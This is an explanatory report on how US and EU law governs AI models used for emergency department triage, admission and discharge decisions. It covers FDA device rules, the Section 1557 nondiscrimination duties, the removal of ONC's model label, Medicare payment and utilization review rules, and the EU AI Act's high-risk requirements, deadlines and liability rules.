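Mount Sinai and other hospitals have built their own admission models. The four conditions depend on what the software is for, and FDA makes no exception in its guidance for hospitals that write their own, so an urgent triage model could be a device even if no company sells it. The University of Kentucky's *Clinical Decision Support Tools*, a checklist based on the 2022 guidance, helps people at the university work out when FDA's rules apply, which suggests that the university takes this possibility seriously. But FDA doesn't explain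 in the guidance how it would enforce the rules against a hospital that uses its model only on its own patients.

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to settle the matter. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he argues that models built and used in academic medical centers should have their own rules rather than be regulated like commercial devices or left unregulated. UC San Diego prefers one approach for all health AI tools, regardless of who develops them.

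A wrong triage level is just as dangerous to a patient no matter who wrote the software, which favors the university's position. But a hospital that builds a model can test it on its own patients before anyone uses it. Lighter rules for hospitals' own models would be easier to defend if the law required hospitals to run those tests and publish the results.

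## What US and EU rules require of hospitals that use these models

Device law mainly applies to the software's maker. Other rules apply to the hospital that uses it, some even if the hospital built the model itself.

A hospital might buy one product that suggests a triage level to the nurse and later helps decide whether to admit the patient. Near the end of the visit, the product estimates the patient's risk of serious harm at home and recommends admission or discharge. Its inputs include age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and the number of earlier visits. In the United States, the hospital must check this product for discrimination, and Medicare limits what software may decide about payment. In the European Union, one law covers both the developer and the hospital, but most of its relevant duties start in December 2027 or later.

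### The duty to look for discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explicitly applied it to "patient care decision support tools" in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024). Any provider that receives Medicare payments must comply, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), so nearly every American hospital must. HHS's definition includes tools that aren't automated, so it covers the ESI even when a nurse works through it on paper.

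The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of the six characteristics, and to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of these tools. These duties began on May 1, 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025).

The imagined product uses age and sex, so both duties apply, but the hospital may keep using these inputs. Suppose the hospital finds that the model suggests level 1 or 2 for 80% of the men who need critical care but only 70% of the women who do. It could lower the threshold for everyone, tell nurses to ignore the suggestion for certain complaints, or ask the developer to correct the model. Lowering the threshold only for women would close the gap most directly, but it would treat patients differently because of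 their sex, so the hospital's lawyers would want to review it first. HHS does not specify how large a gap is acceptable.

Because the first duty depends on a tool's inputs, it can miss bias from other sources. A model that used only vital signs, main complaint and earlier hospital stays would measure none of the six characteristics, but it could still repeat past bias in admissions. The general ban on discrimination covers such a model, but the hospital has no specific duty to look for that bias. DLA Piper also notes that the rule doesn't directly address implicit bias.

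HHS explained that what counts as reasonable depends partly on the hospital's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, and what the developer had told it about possible discrimination. HHS also excluded tools used for purposes such as scheduling and facilities management. A forecast used only to decide how many beds to prepare is therefore probably outside the two duties.

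HHS's Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints and normally tries to reach an agreement with the hospital. If that fails, HHS can cut off federal funding, but there is no fixed fine. Hospitals fear losing funding, and officials are reluctant to cut it off, because few hospitals could survive without Medicare. The two duties were still in the code in February 2026. That October, federal officials cited the nondiscrimination rule when they explained why they were removing a different safeguard.

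### The end of the federal model label

That safeguard was a label for predictive models. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified records, according to National Law Review. Since January 2025, a company that supplied a predictive model with its certified record has had to make 31 facts about the model available to users and manage the model's risks. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists many of these facts, including who built and paid for the model, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, and how well it performs. In a letter about the plan to drop the label, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the label to the nutrition label on food.

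ONC removed both requirements in its HTI-5 final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria, but the final rule removes 14 and revises seven, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). It still removes the label for predictive models. It also ends federal certification audits of how developers watch for drift, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

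ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that the paperwork discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. The first point is surely right, since a triage nurse has no time to read about training data. But Nonalgorithmic argues that the label's main readers were the people who buy and approve hospital software, and a large majority of public comments opposed removing it. HHS expects the whole rule, not just the removal of the labels, to save $1.55 billion.

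The label had limits even before this. It showed how a model performed but set no minimum performance. It was required only for models supplied by the health-record company, so a hospital could use a triage tool from another company, or one it had built itself, without a label. Developers that failed to provide the label risked losing their certification, but no rule required hospitals to look at it.

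From December 28, a hospital that wants this information has to get it by contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing all 31 items into the purchase agreement and asking for them again with each update. A large hospital group can insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

This also makes the Section 1557 duty harder to carry out. The 31 items included whether the model used race, language, sex or age as an input, which the hospital has to find out. If a vendor refuses to disclose this, the hospital might protect itself by arguing that asking was a reasonable effort, but that would not help the patients.

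### The Joint Commission's guidance

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance has seven parts: governance, privacy and openness with patients, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. A hospital following it would have a named group approve a triage model, check how it performs on local patients, and report cases such as a dangerous discharge so that other hospitals can learn from them.

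The guidance is not binding, and a hospital that ignores it faces no fine or loss of accreditation for doing so. In 2025 the two organizations announced more detailed playbooks and a certification program, which is also voluntary. Hospitals would have a much stronger reason to follow the guidance if the Joint Commission made it an accreditation standard, because Medicare accepts the commission's accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets its conditions for participation. Even without that change, a patient's lawyer could cite the guidance in court as a description of what a careful hospital does.

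### Admission as a payment status

A doctor's decision that a patient needs a hospital bed is separate from whether Medicare will pay for an inpatient stay. Payment usually depends on the two-midnight rule, which counts time from when care begins and excludes the triage assessment and any wait between triage and care, even a long one.

A patient's triage level can change how the hospital can bill for the same amount of care. Suppose two patients arrive at 9:45 p.m. on Monday, and each needs 36 hours of care. The nurse puts the first in level 2, and treatment starts at 10 p.m. That patient goes home at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, after two midnights of care, and qualifies as an inpatient. The nurse puts the second in level 3, and treatment starts at 1 a.m. on Tuesday. That patient goes home at 1 p.m. on Wednesday, after one midnight of care, and would normally be in observation.

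The imagined product's discharge function instead estimates how likely the patient is to come to serious harm at home. A patient with a bone infection might have a low risk of dying but need three days of intravenous antibiotics in the hospital, which supports inpatient status. A patient with chest pain might be at higher risk but need only one night of tests, which usually means observation. Billing staff who assigned low-risk patients to observation and higher-risk patients to inpatient status would get both cases wrong.

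Medicare also requires a hospital to have a utilization review committee, which includes at least two doctors and checks whether admissions and long stays are medically necessary. Before the committee decides that an admission was unnecessary, it must give the patient's own doctor a chance to give a view. One member can decide if that doctor agrees or offers no view, but otherwise at least two members must decide. Since February 2025, some patients have been able to appeal when a hospital switches them from inpatient to observation status.

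Using software to pick out cases for the committee seems sensible, but the members must make the decision. If they approved every suggestion without opening the chart, they would be following the rule in form only. A hospital that gets a patient's status wrong may lose the inpatient payment, and one that keeps violating Medicare's conditions can be removed from the program.

Medicare's best-known statement about algorithms is a memo that CMS sent on February 6, 2024, to the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans. These plans cover about half of the people on Medicare. CMS told the insurers that an algorithm may assist with a coverage decision but may not be the sole basis for denying an admission or downgrading it to observation. The insurer must consider the patient's own history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A doctor or another suitable professional must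 review any denial for lack of medical necessity. CMS can fine an insurer that breaks its rules or stop it from enrolling new members. In late 2024, CMS proposed further limits on insurers' use of AI but did not include them in the final rule of April 2025.

The memo does not stop an emergency doctor from sending a patient home because a model rated the patient as low risk. Medicare patients are therefore better protected when an insurer uses an algorithm to deny payment for a hospital stay than when a hospital uses one to advise against admission, although wrongly advising against admission is more likely to be fatal.

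Reviewing denials can change many outcomes. *Nonalgorithmic* describes records from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve certain services in advance. WISeR doesn't cover admission status. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the approval rate to 84%. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). The figures don't show who was right, only that the clinicians were making real decisions. They were working from files with no patient waiting, which is much easier than deciding as a triage nurse.

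### Triage under the EU AI Act

Suppose a public hospital in the Netherlands uses the same product. The EU's 2024 AI Act places its strictest requirements for permitted systems on those it classifies as high-risk. A system can fall into this class because it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, which includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". It can also do so because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an outside safety assessment under laws listed in Annex I, including the law on medical devices.

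The Commission has published draft guidelines on the first route. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reports that they give the example of a system that prioritizes patients in an emergency department, even if it performs no clinical assessment. The guidelines are not binding, and the consultation on them ran until July 23, 2026. But the Act itself lists triage, so it clearly covers the imagined product's first function.

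Advice on discharge is not triage, but the draft treats a system made of several parts as one system, which is high-risk if any part has a listed use. A developer that sells triage and discharge advice together would therefore have to meet the high-risk requirements for both. If sold separately, the discharge function would probably be high-risk only as a medical device. Annex III also covers systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for healthcare. The European Commission gives a system that only identifies people who need preventive care as an example of one outside that category, which suggests that a model of medical need would be outside it too.

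The Act also exempts some systems with a listed use, such as those that only improve the result of a task a person has already completed. Software that checks a nurse's triage level afterward would almost certainly not qualify. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) notes that the exemption is never available for a system that profiles people. In EU law, profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's health, which is what a triage model does.

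### What Articles 14 and 26 ask for

Article 14, on human oversight, applies mainly to the developer, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The developer must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

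For the triage screen, this could mean showing which inputs are missing, giving the nurse an easy way to choose another level, and warning that nurses tend to accept the suggestion. However, the trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness of this tendency does little to prevent it. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, not for triage or discharge.

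Article 26 covers the organization that uses the system, here the hospital. The hospital must:

- follow the developer's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that input data under its control is relevant and representative enough for the purpose;
- monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to be dangerous, and report serious incidents;
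- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell staff before it introduces the system at work.

The requirement of authority and support is the most useful of these for a nurse. A hospital that punished nurses for overrides, or gave them no time to consider a suggestion, would struggle to show that it had met this requirement. The instructions also matter, because a hospital that started using the triage score to decide who can go home would change the product's purpose. Osborne Clarke warns that this can give the hospital the same obligations as a developer. A hospital that builds its own model has those obligations from the start.

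Three more duties apply only to systems with a use listed in Annex III. The hospital must tell patients that it uses such a system to help make decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* places this duty under Article 26(11). A public hospital must also assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. A patient significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. These duties would apply to the triage function but not to a discharge model that is high-risk only as a medical device, even though the discharge model may be more dangerous.

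A hospital that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer that breaks its own duties faces the same maximum. Each country decides whether and how much its public bodies can be fined, so the Dutch hospital's potential fine depends on Dutch law.

### Which date applies to a triage tool

The high-risk requirements were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amendment came into force on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for "stand-alone" systems and August 2, 2028, for systems in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

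A triage tool can be high-risk under both Annex I and Annex III. Software that helps doctors or nurses make decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an outside assessment as a medical device, which makes it high-risk under Annex I. A triage tool is also high-risk under Annex III because of its purpose. Osborne Clarke reports that, in the Commission's draft, the two routes apply at the same time.

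According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, systems classified under Annex III must comply from December 2027, and those classified under Annex I from August 2028. On that reading, a triage tool that is also a medical device has to comply from the earlier date, because it is still an Annex III system. A manufacturer could argue that lawmakers deliberately gave medical devices more time. ICT&health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* (2026) gives August 2028 as the date for all medical-device software, including critical decision support. The Parliament's summary doesn't cover systems that belong in both groups. The first reading fits the Commission's draft better, and a hospital that plans for December 2027 would meet the deadline under either reading.

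| Tool | Route | Likely start |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the waiting line, not a medical device | Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| Suggests triage levels and is a medical device | Both | December 2, 2027 |
| Advises only on discharge and is a medical device | Annex I | August 2, 2028 |
| Forecasts the total number of beds needed | Probably neither | None |

The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude functions that only assist users and whose failure poses no risk to health or safety. This exclusion is little help to makers of triage tools, because a tool's failure could leave a dying patient waiting for care.

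Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system already on the market before the rules for it take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption gives private hospitals a reason not to retrain an old model when they should.

Developers and users of AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the amended law does not require any particular level of knowledge. A hospital can therefore comply by documenting its training, even if the training does not help staff notice a wrong triage level.

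Critics say the Act keeps useful tools away from patients. ICT&health gives the example of OpenEvidence, an AI service that 42% of American doctors reportedly use and that has been unavailable in Europe since April 2026. The company says it cannot realistically meet the high-risk obligations, and it apparently left in anticipation of them, since they had not yet taken effect. The loss is real, but hard to judge without knowing how often such a service would have helped European patients and how often it would have misled their doctors.

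### What counts as clinician review

The US and EU rules differ most in how a clinician's involvement affects the regulation of software. In the United States, it can help exempt software from device regulation if the clinician can check the basis for the advice. Osborne Clarke reports that under the EU draft, adding a clinician's review doesn't change a system's high-risk status, because the law already requires oversight of high-risk systems.

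| Rule | Who reviews | What the reviewer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's exclusion | The clinician using the software | Check the basis for the advice |
| Section 1557 | Nobody in particular | The hospital must reduce discrimination, with or without a reviewer |
| Hospital utilization review | Committee members, mostly doctors | Decide whether the admission was necessary |
| Medicare Advantage | A doctor or other suitable professional | Judge the individual case before a denial |
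| EU AI Act | People the hospital assigns | Understand, override and stop the system |

The EU's approach fits the experiments on automation bias better. If clinicians often accept wrong advice, their presence is a poor reason to exempt the software from other checks. But neither the AI Act nor the American rules set a minimum share of errors that reviewers have to catch. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", which a regulator could interpret as requiring evidence that oversight works. A developer that had tested its triage screen on nurses, with planted errors and realistic time pressure, would then be in a much stronger position than one that had only added a warning.

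Unlike the other rules, the Medicare Advantage rule requires human judgment for denials, the decision that can hurt the patient, and lets approvals go through with less scrutiny. A hospital could copy this by requiring a doctor to examine the patient and record a reason before every discharge that the model recommends, while letting staff act immediately on a recommendation to admit.

### Who answers for the decision

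American officials have addressed responsibility for decisions made with these models in more detail than the law does. When HHS proposed the Section 1557 rule in 2022, it said that hospitals would not be liable for algorithms they had not developed but could be liable for decisions they made by relying on them. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors, said in 2024 that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. That statement isn't law, but licensing boards may follow it.

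In a malpractice case, the usual question is whether the clinician acted as a reasonable colleague would have. Under that standard, a clinician can be faulted for following a model or for overriding it. A doctor who sends home a patient with obvious warning signs can't use a low risk score as a defense. A nurse who dismisses a correct alert from the model may have to explain why, with both the alert and the override in the record. A short reason written at the time would help the nurse.

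US federal law requires an emergency department to give a medical screening examination to anyone who comes in and asks for care, and CMS does not accept triage as that examination. A hospital that turned a patient away because of a level 5 triage rating would break this law, whether a clinician or a model assigned the rating.

In Europe, the AI Act provides for fines but doesn't decide who compensates an injured patient. A separate EU directive on defective products treats software, including AI, as a product. EU countries must apply it to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. A patient harmed by a defective triage tool will be able to claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence, and a court can presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. Claims against the hospital or the doctor still depend on each country's own law. The AI Act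 requires hospitals to keep logs for at least six months, which may be too short for these claims because patients often sue years after the visit. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months could be unable to show what the nurse saw on the screen.
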